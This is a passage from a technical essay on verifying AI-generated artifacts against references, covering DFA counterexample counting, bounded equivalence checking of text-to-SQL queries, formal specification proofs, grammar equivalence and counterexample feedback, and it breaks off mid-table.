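Each coefficient is half the number of strings of that length, as expected. The rules work only if each string matches the expression in exactly one way, as it does here. For other languages, Clun and colleagues start from a DFA, which guarantees this.

They checked the method against uniform sampling, drawing strings of each length until the relevant automaton had accepted 1,000. The average difference was 0.44 percentage points for precision and 0.22 for recall, within the expected sampling error. Random walks were less reliable even when compared length by length, because they favour some strings over others of the same length. For one pair of automata, the walks gave a recall of about 0.8 for long strings when the true value was 0.3.

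The exact counts also show that a single accuracy figure can mislead. The calculation finished within two days for 61 of the 82 pairs. As Clun and colleagues raised the maximum length from 0 to 200, recall ranged from 0 to 1 for 54 of those pairs, and precision did so for 20. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each length when nobody knows which lengths matter.

For lengths up to 15, a grader can count the counterexamples with a much simpler calculation. For each pair of states, one from the artifact and one from the reference, it stores the number of strings of the current length that lead to that pair. At length 0, the only string is the empty one, which leads to the pair of start states. For the next length, the grader takes each pair and, for each letter, adds the pair's count to the new count of the pair that letter leads to. The number of counterexamples at each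 length is the sum of the counts for pairs in which exactly one state accepts. Two 13-state machines have 169 pairs, so with two letters this takes at most 169 × 2 × 15 = 5,070 additions and gives the exact mismatch rate under the benchmark's distribution.

A grader that can do this can also run an exact equivalence check, which is enough to decide whether an artifact is right or wrong. Unlike that check, counting also measures how wrong the artifact is.

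### Partial credit and the machine that accepts everything

Alur, D'Antoni and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Grading of DFA Constructions*, used such a measure to give students partial credit. Like FSM Builder, the Illinois teaching tool, they divide the number of misclassified strings at each length by the number of strings of that length in the reference language. They define the score as the limit of this ratio as the length grows, but the limit may not exist. For example, if the reference accepts every string and the student's machine accepts only strings of even length, the ratio alternates between 0 and 1. In practice, they take the same average as FSM Builder, over lengths from 0 to twice the number of states in the smallest correct DFA.

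One of their problems is to build a machine for the strings that contain ab exactly twice. A student's machine accepted no wrong strings but rejected some right ones, such as ababb. Its average was 0.09, which the tool converted to a grade of 6 out of 10.

The tool calculates two other scores. One depends on how many changes would repair the student's DFA, and the other on how far a logical description of the student's language is from a description of the right one. The final grade is the highest of the three. On six problems, these grades correlated with one instructor's at between 0.63 and 0.83, while two instructors' grades correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.90. The tool was more consistent than either instructor. When several students submitted the same wrong DFA, it always gave 7 points. One instructor gave five identical copies 4, 5, 7, 7 and 7 points, and the other gave them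 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8.

Smearsoll and Bezáková (2023), in *Partial Credit Grading of DFAs*, tried the three scores on ten sample answers to each of two problems. The results mostly matched a marking guide based on those of four instructors. But they found that a machine that accepts every string gets an inflated score if the reference language contains almost all strings, and they saw no clear way to detect such cases automatically.

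The forbidden-word exercise shows how inflated the score can be. The reference has 12 states, so the average covers lengths 0 to 24. A machine that accepts every string makes no mistakes up to length 10 and misclassifies fewer than 1% of the strings at each length from 11 to 24. Its average error is about 0.002, so a student who ignored the forbidden word would lose almost nothing. Under the original definition, where the length grows without limit, the same machine would get the worst possible score, because almost every sufficiently long string contains the word.

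The tool takes the highest of its three scores, so the other two cannot correct an inflated one. Alur and colleagues deduct extra points when the student's language needs fewer states than the reference, which would lower the grade in this case. The deduction would not lower the grade of an equally wrong machine whose language needs as many states as the reference.

### Choosing better random strings

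A grader without an exact check can still improve its sample, for example by changing how many strings of each length it tests. The following table compares the sample from the benchmark's code with 2,000 different strings drawn uniformly from all strings of 7 to 15 letters.

| Error | Chance of escape, benchmark's code | Chance of escape, uniform sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on a single string of 7 letters | 15% | 97% |
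| Ignores a forbidden word of 11 letters | 17% | 2% |
| Ignores a forbidden word of 13 letters | 84% | 59% |

The uniform sample is better at finding errors that affect many long strings, while the code's method is better at finding errors confined to short strings. Raising the exhaustive limit, as suggested earlier, would cover the short strings and leave the random draws for longer ones.

A second improvement is to balance accepted and rejected strings, because the test needs both. The forbidden-word reference rejects every string that contains the word, and one such string is enough to show that the machine that accepts everything is wrong. *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) gives the example of a reference that accepts only strings of 1s and a machine that accepts every binary string. Both accept every string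 in the reference language, so accepted examples alone cannot distinguish them.

Producing balanced samples takes more work than picking random letters. With a DFA for the reference, a program can count the accepted completions of the required length from each state and choose each letter in proportion to the number of completions that follow it. This makes all accepted strings of a given length equally likely. With only a regular expression, the program can choose at random between alternatives and repeat starred parts a random number of times. This produces matching strings, but some will be much more likely than others.

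Balancing by the reference's verdicts does not help with every error. Suppose the reference accepts strings with an even number of a's, and the artifact does the same until it reads abbaababbab, after which all its verdicts are reversed. Strings containing that word are rare among both accepted and rejected strings, so the error remains hard to find. Covering the artifact's transitions helps here, because some transition completes the word, and any string that takes this transition is a counterexample. The benchmark's grader has the artifact's full transition table but uses only the artifact's alphabet to choose test strings.

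Tests that cover every transition can also miss errors. In the earlier four-state machine with one wrong transition, the string abb takes that transition and still gets the right verdict, and the error shows only when another a follows. A grader should therefore continue past each transition with several different endings. The W-method does this systematically, but its test suites were too large for most of the automata that Clun and colleagues studied. The inferred automata had on average 247 more states than the references, and the method finished within two days for only 2 of the 82 pairs.

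Complete test suites are also unreliable for measuring how wrong a machine is. Clun and colleagues built two faulty machines, one that wrongly rejects 11 strings of up to 10 letters and one that wrongly rejects 64. On the W-method's test strings, the first had a recall of 96% and the second 98%, so the machine with more errors scored higher.

Tests chosen from a machine's structure can still save time when an exact check is available. Alur and colleagues' tool searches many candidate logical formulas for one that describes a student's language. It first tests each candidate on strings chosen to reach every state and transition of the student's DFA, then runs the exact comparison only on those that pass. This made the search about 300 times faster, and the exact comparison still decides which formula the tool accepts.

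## Bounded equivalence for database queries, grammars and specifications

A grader can always check exactly whether two DFAs are equivalent, but no algorithm decides equivalence for all SQL queries, all context-free grammars or all logical specifications of programs. For these answers, a grader can search for counterexamples up to a stated size, or it can look for a proof of equivalence, though it will sometimes fail to find one.

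Testing all strings of up to m + n − 2 letters is enough for DFAs. But as with Horn programs, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test size for every pair of grammars, because it would make their equivalence decidable, and it is undecidable.

### From two queries to one formula

In text-to-SQL tasks, a model receives a question in English and a description of a database's tables, and writes a query that should return the answer. BIRD, a leading benchmark, supplies a reference query for each question. Its official grader runs the model's query and the reference query on one test database and compares the sets of rows they return.

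In *SPOTIT*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) follow this test with a search for a counterexample. They call two queries boundedly equivalent for a limit K if both return the same result on every database that obeys the schema and has at most K rows in each table. The schema lists the tables and columns and sets rules for them, such as which columns must hold unique values.

A grader can list all strings up to a length limit but not all databases up to a row limit, because a cell may hold any of infinitely many numbers. SpotIt therefore builds on VeriEQL, a checker that Yang He and colleagues published in 2024. VeriEQL treats the cells as unknowns and writes a formula that is true when the two queries return different results. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

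Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a table R that has a column called id, and two queries:

`SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1`

`SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2`

With K = 1, let x be the id in the only row of R. The first query returns at most one row. Let u be the value in that row, and let d₁ be true if the row is missing. For the second query, v and d₂ have the same meanings. The formula combines three conditions:

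1. If x > 1, then u = x and d₁ is false. If x ≤ 1, then d₁ is true.
2. If x > 2, then v = x and d₂ is false. If x ≤ 2, then d₂ is true.
3. The results differ: either exactly one of the two rows is missing, or both are present and u ≠ v.

The only solution is x = 2, where the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing. The counterexample is a table with a single row whose id is 2.

If the second query had the condition id >= 2, no whole number x would satisfy the formula, and the queries would be equivalent for K = 1. They would then also be equivalent on tables of any size, because both queries test each row separately. Queries that count or sort rows can need a much larger K. Suppose the task is to return the ten most expensive products and the artifact omits the limit. Both the correct query and the artifact return every product in a table of up to ten rows, so they first differ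 at eleven rows.

SpotIt raises K step by step from 1 to 5 and stops when the solver finds a counterexample. It then runs both queries on that database in SQLite, an ordinary database program, because the formula does not capture every detail of a real system's behavior, such as how it sorts rows with missing values. For the ten systems in the study, the two queries also gave different results in SQLite on 93% to 96% of the solver's counterexamples.

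Klopfenstein and colleagues also extended VeriEQL to handle text and calendar dates, including leap years. This raised the share of query pairs that the checker can express as a formula from 84–87% to 94–97%. If a query uses an unsupported feature, or the solver exceeds its 600-second limit, the artifact keeps its pass from the official test.

### What a single test database misses

The study covers ten text-to-SQL systems and BIRD's 1,533 development questions. For the "shared" scores in the table, each system is also tested on the counterexamples found for the other nine. The last column gives each system's rank under the three measures, in the same order as the scores.

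| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt, shared | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% | 58.80% | 57.82% | 1 → 3 → 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 59.84% | 59.13% | 2 → 1 → 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 55.87% | 55.02% | 3 → 6 → 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 59.45% | 59.00% | 4 → 2 → 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17% | 58.54% | 57.95% | 5 → 4 → 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 56.58% | 55.80% | 6 → 5 → 5 |
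| OmniSQL | 66.88% | 54.69% | 54.04% | 7 → 7 → 7 |
| GSR | 66.49% | 54.56% | 53.72% | 8 → 8 → 8 |
| CHESS | 63.62% | 52.87% | 52.35% | 9 → 9 → 9 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43% | 51.37% | 50.98% | 10 → 10 → 10 |

The paper's introduction reports an accuracy loss of 11.3 to 14.2%, while its results table gives 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or 10.2 to 14.3 with shared counterexamples. The larger CSC-SQL system loses 207 of its 1,094 passes, or 19%, and falls from first place to fourth. The top five systems were only about two points apart on the official test, so a difference of a few points in how often each benefited from a weak test was enough to reorder them.

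These losses measure disagreement with the reference, which may itself be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 CSC-SQL queries for which SpotIt had found a counterexample. The CSC-SQL query was at fault in 26% of cases, the reference was at fault in 64%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. If the sample is typical, CSC-SQL's own errors account for just over three of the 12.5 points it lost to SpotIt before sharing.

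One faulty reference query answers a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. It should exclude the test results '-' and '+-', but its condition reads `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats '+-' on its own as false, so the query excludes only '-'. On BIRD's test database, the reference and a generated query both return 1989-08-28. SpotIt's counterexample contains one patient with one result, '+-'. The generated query correctly returns nothing, while the reference returns the patient's date of birth. All ten systems wrote queries that disagree with this reference.

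On 36 questions, all ten queries passed the official test but failed the bounded check. Klopfenstein and colleagues attributed 31 of these cases to a bad reference, three to ambiguity and two to the systems, so agreement among the systems was often a sign that the reference was wrong.

They also varied K from 1 to 7 for the larger CSC-SQL system. The search found many more counterexamples at K = 2 than at K = 1, and few new ones beyond K = 3. The small scope hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a search that ends at seven rows cannot find errors that need eleven. Larger values of K also make the problem harder to solve, so the time limit could explain some of the drop in new counterexamples.

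The official test compensates for part of this weakness. BIRD's databases have between about 1,000 and 135,000 rows, so a query that omits a limit of ten will usually fail on them. SpotIt examines only queries that have passed on one of these large databases, and a solver then constructs small databases that expose errors that depend on unusual values. An incorrect query passes both tests if its error appears only with many rows and a combination of values that the official database lacks.

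Unsupported features matter more on harder questions. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complex queries. SpotIt found counterexamples for 16 of the 46 OmniSQL queries that had passed the official test, and for 8 of the 57 GPT-5 queries that had. But it could express only 60.9% of the pairs for OmniSQL and 50.9% for GPT-5. Nearly half of GPT-5's passing queries may therefore not have been checked further, so its lower failure rate is weak evidence that its queries were better.

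### Generating databases that expose errors

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates test databases instead of trying to prove that no small counterexample exists. Its opening example asks for the players with the highest rating. The reference returns every player with that rating, while the artifact sorts the players by rating and returns only the first. The two differ only if players tie for first place, which may never happen in a database filled with random ratings.

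ParSEval starts from a query's logical plan, a tree of operations such as filtering, joining and grouping. Each operation can behave in several ways. For instance, a row may satisfy or fail a condition, and a join may or may not find a matching row. ParSEval writes these behaviours as constraints and uses a solver to find small databases that produce them. It then runs both queries on each database.

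One example is a query for players under 25 with a rating above 8. The first database has Abby, aged 20 with a rating of 8.5, and Burnie, aged 26 with a rating of 7.0. Abby meets both conditions and Burnie meets neither. The second database changes Burnie's age to 24, so Burnie passes the age filter but has no match among the players with high ratings. An answer that handles failed matches differently can pass on the first database and fail on the second.

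Databases that covered only the ways in which operations produce a row disproved the equivalence of 48% of the query pairs from BIRD. Also covering the ways in which operations fail to produce a row raised this to 58%. Trying further combinations of these behaviours found no more errors and increased the average time from 7.6 to 20.8 seconds.

To measure miss rates, Chen and colleagues labelled by hand all 1,534 queries that one text-to-SQL system wrote for BIRD. They judged 979 not equivalent to the reference.

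| Method | How it works | Share of the 979 caught |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | Attempts to prove or disprove equivalence | 27.89% |
| VeriEQL, original version | Bounded search with a solver | 46.17% |
| Spider-TS | Randomly generated databases | 76.30% |
| ParSEval | Databases that cover the query plan | 91.01% |

VeriEQL missed more than half, largely because it did not support many of the features in these queries. This was the version before SpotIt's extensions, so the result does not show how SpotIt would compare with ParSEval. ParSEval's misses included nine pairs that differ only when certain cells are empty. Its databases did not vary the number of empty cells enough to reveal the differences.

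ParSEval can also prepare a fixed set of databases from the reference queries alone, before any model has answered. Of 979 wrong queries, this set missed 41 (4%), while BIRD's official databases, which are about 20 times as large on disk, missed 180 (18%). The percentages of disproved pairs in the same paper imply somewhat higher miss rates, about 7% and 21%. One query that the official databases failed to catch selected single payments above 100,000, while the reference selected customers whose payments totaled more than 100,000.

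The hand labels also provide a check on SpotIt's findings by a different method. 49.7% of this system's queries passed the tests on BIRD's databases, but only 36.2% were equivalent to their references. This 13.5-point difference is close to the drops in accuracy that SpotIt found for newer systems.

A test set prepared in advance can miss errors in which the artifact joins a table that the reference never uses, because the set may contain no suitable rows for that table. A search that uses both queries does not have this limitation. ParSEval detected such errors when it received both queries.

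### Counterexamples that would never occur

A solver looks for any database the schema permits, however odd, on which the two queries give different results. For a question about the average "build-up play speed" of the football team Heart of Midlothian, the artifact used SQL's average function, which ignores missing values. The reference divided the sum by the number of rows, including any where the speed was missing. No speeds are missing in BIRD's data, but SpotIt found a database with one missing speed and one speed of −2, on which the artifact returns −2 and the reference −1.

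Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, therefore restrict the search to more realistic databases. Their program examines each benchmark database for five kinds of regularity:

- A number stays within a certain range.
- A column contains only values from a short list.
- A column has no missing values.
- One column determines another, as a country code determines the country's name.
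- One number in a row is never greater than another.

Some of these regularities are accidents of the data, so the language model GPT-5.1 reviewed them. It kept 1,916 of 6,264 and widened some ranges, and the solver then used the remaining regularities as constraints.

Tremante and colleagues kept the limit of five rows per table, citing the earlier finding that values of K from 3 upwards add few counterexamples. The larger CSC-SQL system scored 71.32% on the official test, 60.10% under the unrestricted search (the 2025 paper had reported 58.80%) and 63.43% with the reviewed constraints. Across the ten systems, the constraints removed between 25% and 32% of the disagreements, leaving scores 6 to 9 points below those on the official test. Most of the disagreements that SpotIt had found therefore do not depend on violating these constraints.

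The review step matters because constraints copied from the data can hide errors. One question concerns districts where the average income exceeds 8,000 but is no more than 9,000. The reference uses SQL's BETWEEN, which wrongly includes 8,000, while the artifact excludes it. Incomes in the test database start at 8,110, so the official test could not distinguish the two queries. A constraint that kept incomes within the observed range would have ruled out the only value that exposes the mistake. GPT-5.1 judged the range too narrow, and SpotIt+ found a counterexample with an income of exactly 8,000.

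But the review also makes the verdict depend on a model's judgment. One question asks for the most common type of chemical bond, and another for the most common nationality among racing drivers. In both cases, the artifact counts only the rows where the value is present, and the reference counts all rows. The artifact passed on the bond question because GPT-5.1 accepted that a bond always has a type, but failed on the driver question because GPT-5.1 did not accept that a driver always has a recorded nationality.

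Whether an unrealistic counterexample should count depends on how the verdict will be used. A company that will run the query on future data has reason to care about any database its schema allows, but a user with one well-kept database may not. Tremante and colleagues let the user choose the constraints. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a later version of their tool in *ParSEval*, which lets users compare results under different assumptions. One setting controls whether duplicate rows matter; BIRD's official comparison ignores duplicates.

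A benchmark would be fairest if it put its assumptions in the schema, which the model receives before it answers. If the input doesn't specify whether a speed can be missing, the model can't determine which of two queries the grader will accept. When a benchmark omits the assumptions, the unrestricted and restricted scores are both informative, and the difference between them shows how much depends on those assumptions.

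### Proofs of equivalence

A grader can also try to prove that the artifact and the reference agree on every input. A valid proof rules out a false pass if the reference is correct. But a failed attempt may mean that the artifact and the reference differ or that the prover was too weak. Another correct answer to Chen and colleagues' question about the highest-rated players compares each rating with the maximum. This query is equivalent to the reference, but three earlier SQL verifiers failed to prove the equivalence within six minutes.

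*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such proofs succeed for program specifications. A specification is a logical condition that relates a program's input to its permitted outputs without fixing how the program works. One task is to sort the list elements at positions divisible by three and leave the rest in place. Its specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the elements at positions divisible by three in order and the others unchanged. Without the rearrangement condition, a program could replace every third element with 0 and still satisfy the other two.

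The study used the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. Experts wrote a reference specification for each problem in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Six language models wrote specifications for the same problems. To test a specification, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each of the problem's known correct input-output pairs, 756 on average. Gemini then tried to prove that the specification also accepts any of ten wrong pairs. A successful proof showed that the specification was too permissive.

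Only 50 of the 164 expert specifications passed. Yang and colleagues accept that these specifications may contain errors, but they attribute much of the failure to the difficulty of the proofs. The best specifications from the six models covered 59 problems, and on 29 problems both an expert's and a model's specification passed every test.

For each of those 29 problems, Gemini tried to prove that the two specifications imply each other. It proved both directions for nine problems (31.0%) and neither direction for 17. For the other three it proved only one direction, but Yang and colleagues checked these pairs by hand and found them equivalent.

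The 31.0% is therefore a lower limit on the share of the 29 pairs that are equivalent. Counting the three inspected pairs raises it to 41%, and the true share could be anywhere from there to 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that 69% of the specifications that passed the tests were wrong. Settling any of the remaining 17 pairs would require either a proof or an input-output pair that one specification accepts and the other rejects.

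The tests for permissiveness have a similar weakness that favours the artifact. For all six models, every specification that passed on the correct pairs also passed on the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications were precise, but a weak prover could also explain it, because a specification fails this stage only if Gemini proves that it accepts a wrong pair.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference specifications. The model writes both a program and its specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. The pair earns an "equivalence score" if Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification and that the specification permits no output except the program's own.

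They explain the second proof with a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. Suppose its specification requires only that the result is at least a. Dafny takes an arbitrary number that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. With a = 1 and b = 2, the specification allows 5 but the program returns 2, so the proof fails. Also requiring the result to be at least b would not be enough, since 5 would still qualify. The specification must also require the result to be either a or b.

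The share of published specifications that receive the score is 76.22% in the benchmark DafnySynthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench, whose makers did not intend its specifications to be complete. Some of the failures come from real faults. In a sample of 50 from DafnySynthesis, an earlier review had identified faults in 10%, and Zeng and colleagues found nine more examples with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code. But Dafny also rejects true statements that it cannot prove, so the percentages may understate how many specifications are complete.

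Once the reference is replaced, a program and its specification can match each other and still not answer the question. If a program always returns 0 and its specification requires the result to be 0, the pair gets a perfect score on any task. Of the three commercial models in the main comparison, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching pairs on Zeng and colleagues' new synthetic problems, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of these pairs contained simplified programs that did not do what the problem asked. The benchmark therefore has a second step, which translates the specification back into English and asks another language model whether it fits the original question, but this step, unlike the first, does not give a proof.

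SpotIt searches for counterexamples and counts an undecided artifact as correct, so its score is an upper limit on agreement with the reference. Searching for proofs and counting only the artifacts proved equivalent to it gives a lower limit. A grader that ran both searches could report the undecided cases separately, and their number would be the gap between the two limits.

### Context-free grammars

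A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings. In the grammar

S → aSb | ε

the symbol S can become either aSb or the empty string. Starting from S, this produces ε, ab, aabb and so on, always with as many b's as a's. No DFA accepts this language, because the number of a's to remember has no limit.

A program can decide whether a grammar generates any one given string, so it can compare two grammars on every string up to a chosen length. If the grammars differ, a search through longer and longer strings will eventually find a counterexample. If they are equivalent, the search never ends. An artifact with the rule

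S → ε | ab | aabb | aaabbb

agrees with the reference above on every string of up to seven letters and first fails on aaaabbbb. Random letters would rarely expose it, because that string is one of 256 with eight letters. Strings generated from the reference grammar would find the error much sooner.

Automata Tutor already grades such answers. D'Antoni and colleagues list exercises in which students construct a grammar for a described language or convert a grammar to a standard form. For pushdown automata, which describe the same languages as grammars, the tool tests answers on random strings.

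Schmellenkamp, Zeume and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Explaining (In-)equivalence of Context-Free Grammars*, combine several partial methods to decide more cases outright. The simplest brings each grammar into a canonical form, so that grammars that differ only in the names of their symbols become identical. This would match T → aTb | ε with the reference. It would not match

S → aaSbb | ab | ε

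which generates the same language by different rules.

Another method applies transformations that turn one grammar into another. Replacing the S inside aSb with each of its two options gives aaSbb and ab, which turns the reference into the grammar above. The framework also uses transformations to recognise inequivalent grammars that are sufficiently similar, which helps explain errors to students. It has theory-based comparison algorithms for a large class of context-free languages.

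Schmellenkamp and colleagues evaluated the framework on large collections of data from educational systems, and it handled a large portion of them. Undecidability means that no method can handle every pair, but a grader can still decide equivalence for most of the grammars that students write. The grader can then run a bounded test on the remaining pairs, and only those need a verdict weaker than a proof.

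## Counterexamples and repeatable runs

A grader is a program and can have bugs, so it helps if other people can check a verdict without relying on the grader's code. A counterexample makes this possible. Shelat and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-Flash's answer to the fourth-to-last-letter problem wrongly accepts the string aabbaba. Anyone with the printed transition table can follow the string by hand:

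q0 → q2 → q3 → q8 → q10 → q13 → q12 → q9

The state q9 is accepting, but the fourth-to-last letter of aabbaba is b, so a correct machine would reject the string. This proves the answer wrong even if the program that found the string had many bugs.

### What to record

Saving the artifact's and the reference's results with each string, as the benchmark's grader does, is useful when a later check gives a different result. The saved results show whether the artifact or the reference has changed.

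The record should also identify the exact artifact and reference, because people sometimes edit files or correct faulty references without renaming them. A cryptographic hash can identify each file. It is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The record should include the versions of the grader and of Python as well. They matter little for a counterexample, which anyone can check by hand, but a pass means only that one particular program found no counterexample, so nobody can repeat the run without that program.

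The benchmark's records fall short of this. The grader's report on an answer contains the answer's file name and the test results, but no hashes or version numbers. The transition table is in a second file and the reference expression in a third. The dataset consists of PDFs, so someone has to transcribe the reference tables before a program can read them. According to the paper's introduction, the model outputs are public, but an appendix lists only "sample model outputs and validation reports". If only samples are available, outsiders cannot check most of the verdicts.

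### Short counterexamples

Gemini's machine also wrongly accepts aaa, which is more useful for diagnosing the mistake. The string aabbaba doesn't show which condition the machine mishandles, because it breaks both. Its fourth-to-last letter is b, and it has bb before an a. The string aaa contains no b, so the ban on bb cannot be involved. It has no fourth-to-last letter, but its third-to-last letter is a, which suggests that the machine counts three letters from the end instead of four.

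The transition table confirms this. Gemini's machine rejects every string that begins with bb, and it accepts any other string exactly when the third-to-last letter is a. This is a standard textbook exercise with the bb rule added, which fits Shelat and colleagues' view that models fall back on familiar constructions.

When both machines are available as DFAs, a breadth-first search over pairs of states finds a shortest counterexample. An exhaustive test in order of length also finds one, provided it is within the length limit. Random tests often find a longer string first, but a program can then shrink it. A simple method is to delete one letter at a time, from left to right, until a shorter string is still a counterexample, and then to start again from that string. Applied to aabbaba, this gives

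aabbaba → abbaba → ababa → baba → aba

after eight trials. The last three trials delete each letter of aba in turn, and on the resulting strings (ba, aa and ab) the machine is right. The result has three letters, as few as any counterexample to this machine.

Shrinking only requires running the artifact and the reference, so it also works on artifacts whose states are hidden. But it can get stuck if it deletes one letter at a time. The DFAs that count letters in cycles of four and five disagree at length 13 but not at length 12, so if a random test finds a 13-letter counterexample, deleting any single letter removes the disagreement and shrinking stops immediately. Deleting several neighbouring letters at a time would help here, since the machines also disagree at lengths 7, 8 and 11.

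### What a limit of 100 hides

The benchmark's grader stops at 100 counterexamples, so a total of 100 in its summary means "100 or more". A machine that gives the wrong answer on every string reaches the limit after 100 tests, while the machines with cycles of four and five, which are wrong less often, reach it after about 320. The summary shows 100 counterexamples in both cases, and only the number of strings tested suggests the difference.

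The limit can also misrepresent the kinds of errors a machine makes. On longer strings, GPT-5.1's 33-state machine mostly errs by accepting strings it should reject, but its 42 wrong rejections of short strings come first and leave room for only 58 other examples. With a three-letter alphabet, a machine that wrongly rejects 100 of the 1,093 short strings hits the limit before any random strings are tested.

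A better report would count every mismatch, separate wrongly accepted from wrongly rejected strings, and keep a shortest example of each. The program would need no more test strings per artifact than it already runs on a correct answer.

### Evidence that two machines are equivalent

A report that "2,127 strings produced no counterexamples" is much harder to check than a counterexample. To confirm it, a reader has to obtain the strings and run them all again, which shows only that the machines agree on those strings. A broken grader could also print the same sentence without ever running the artifact.

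For two DFAs, the search over pairs of states can provide better evidence. The grader saves the list of pairs it reached, with one state from the artifact and one from the reference in each pair. A reader then checks that

- the list contains the pair of start states;
- in every pair, both states accept or both reject;
- from every pair, each letter leads to another pair on the list.

If all three hold, the machines are equivalent. The empty string leads to a listed pair, and each further letter leads from a listed pair to a listed pair, so every string ends at one. Computer scientists call such a list a bisimulation. The following bisimulation, with GPT-5.1's state first in each pair, proves that GPT-5.1's and Gemini's answers to the third-to-last-letter exercise are equivalent.

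| Pair | Both accept or both reject? | Next pair on a | Next pair on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, q0 | both reject | q1, q1 | q0, q0 |
| q1, q1 | both reject | q3, q2 | q2, q3 |
| q2, q3 | both reject | q5, q6 | q4, q7 |
| q3, q2 | both reject | q7, q4 | q6, q5 |
| q4, q7 | both accept | q1, q1 | q0, q0 |
| q5, q6 | both accept | q3, q2 | q2, q3 |
| q6, q5 | both accept | q5, q6 | q4, q7 |
| q7, q4 | both accept | q7, q4 | q6, q5 |

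A reader can check the list against the two transition tables in a few minutes. It does not matter whether a careful program, a faulty one or a language model wrote the list, because any error in it would violate one of the three conditions. For larger machines, a short independent program can do the check.

If the reference is a regular expression, each state of the artifact can be labeled with a derivative, the expression for what may still follow. Shelat and colleagues print such labels for the machine that wrongly accepts bb when the language is b(a+b)\*ab. The label of q1 is (a+b)\*ab, meaning that the rest of the string must end in ab. This label makes a faulty transition easy to find. After another b, the rest of the string must still end in ab, so the machine should stay in q1, but the model sent it to q3, an accepting state.

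Labels can also help people. *How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?* (D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues, 2015) describes ProofChecker, a tool in which students label each state with a condition. For a machine with n states, the tool generates all strings of up to n + 2 letters and checks whether each string satisfies the condition of the state it reaches. This can expose a wrong condition but cannot in general prove that a condition is right, because the condition may be a function describing a language that needs many more states than the machine has.

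### Counterexamples as hints for models

A counterexample can also help whoever wrote the artifact to correct it. Shelat and colleagues tested this on problems that the models had answered incorrectly under direct prompting. A model first received examples of misclassified strings. If its next answer was still wrong, it received a hint about where the error was, and if that failed too, an explicit description of the error. The table gives the percentage of these problems solved at each stage.

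| Model | Difficulty | After counterexamples | After location hint | After explicit description | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Easy | 60.13% | 15.50% | 24.37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Medium | 10.13% | 16.10% | 36.17% | 37.60% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hard | 30.76% | 15.38% | 0% | 53.86% |
| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Easy | 85.25% | 14.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Medium | 39.20% | 27.67% | 13.33% | 19.80% |
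| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | Hard | 52.93% | 7.83% | 0% | 39.24% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Easy | 57.45% | 42.55% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Medium | 49.13% | 12.47% | 12.37% | 26.03% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Hard | 31.79% | 6.88% | 16.31% | 45.02% |

The models eventually solved every easy problem but never solved 20% to 38% of the medium ones and 39% to 54% of the hard ones. Shelat and colleagues conclude that hints help with local misunderstandings but do not reliably repair a machine whose overall structure is wrong. With counterexamples alone, however, both GPT-5.1 and Grok recovered more often on hard problems than on medium ones. The paper doesn't give the number of problems in each group. GPT-5.1's results on hard problems are almost exactly 4, 2 and 7 out of 13, so the sample may be small.

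It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hints. The models had no memory of earlier requests, and the printed prompts repeat the problem but not the model's previous DFA. A model was therefore told that its last answer was wrong without being shown that answer. It could use the misclassified strings as examples of the language, but it had to build a new DFA instead of repairing the old one.

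The location hint was even less informative under these conditions. The printed version indicates that at least one transition is wrong, without identifying it, and no longer includes the misclassified strings. This is almost no help to a model that cannot see its own transitions. Yet after the location hint, models solved between 10% and 100% of the remaining problems, depending on the model and the difficulty. This suggests that a second or third attempt helps by itself. A control group that retried without a hint would have measured this effect, but the study had none.

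The choice of strings also matters. Shelat and colleagues planned to show both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected strings, but their printed example, for the language b\*a(a+ba)\*bb(a+b)\* + b\*bb\*a(a+b)\*, lists only ba, bba and baa, all of which the model's machine wrongly rejected. All three begin with b and contain an a, so they give no information about strings that begin with a, which belong to the language only if they contain bb. The explicit description in the same example shows that the machine also wrongly accepts aabab, which begins with a and does not contain bb. Including aabab in the first hint would probably have been more useful than a third string beginning with b.

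### Counterexamples as feedback for students

D'Antoni and colleagues randomly assigned 377 students at two American universities to one of three kinds of feedback. Some learned only whether their DFA was correct, some also received a counterexample, and some received a hint in words. The hints came from the partial-credit methods of Alur and colleagues. A hint might describe the language that the student's DFA accepted or a set of misclassified strings, or it might point to a state whose transitions needed changing. Students could submit each of the four main homework problems as often as they liked.

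| Measure | Right or wrong only | Counterexample | Hint in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attempts per problem | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
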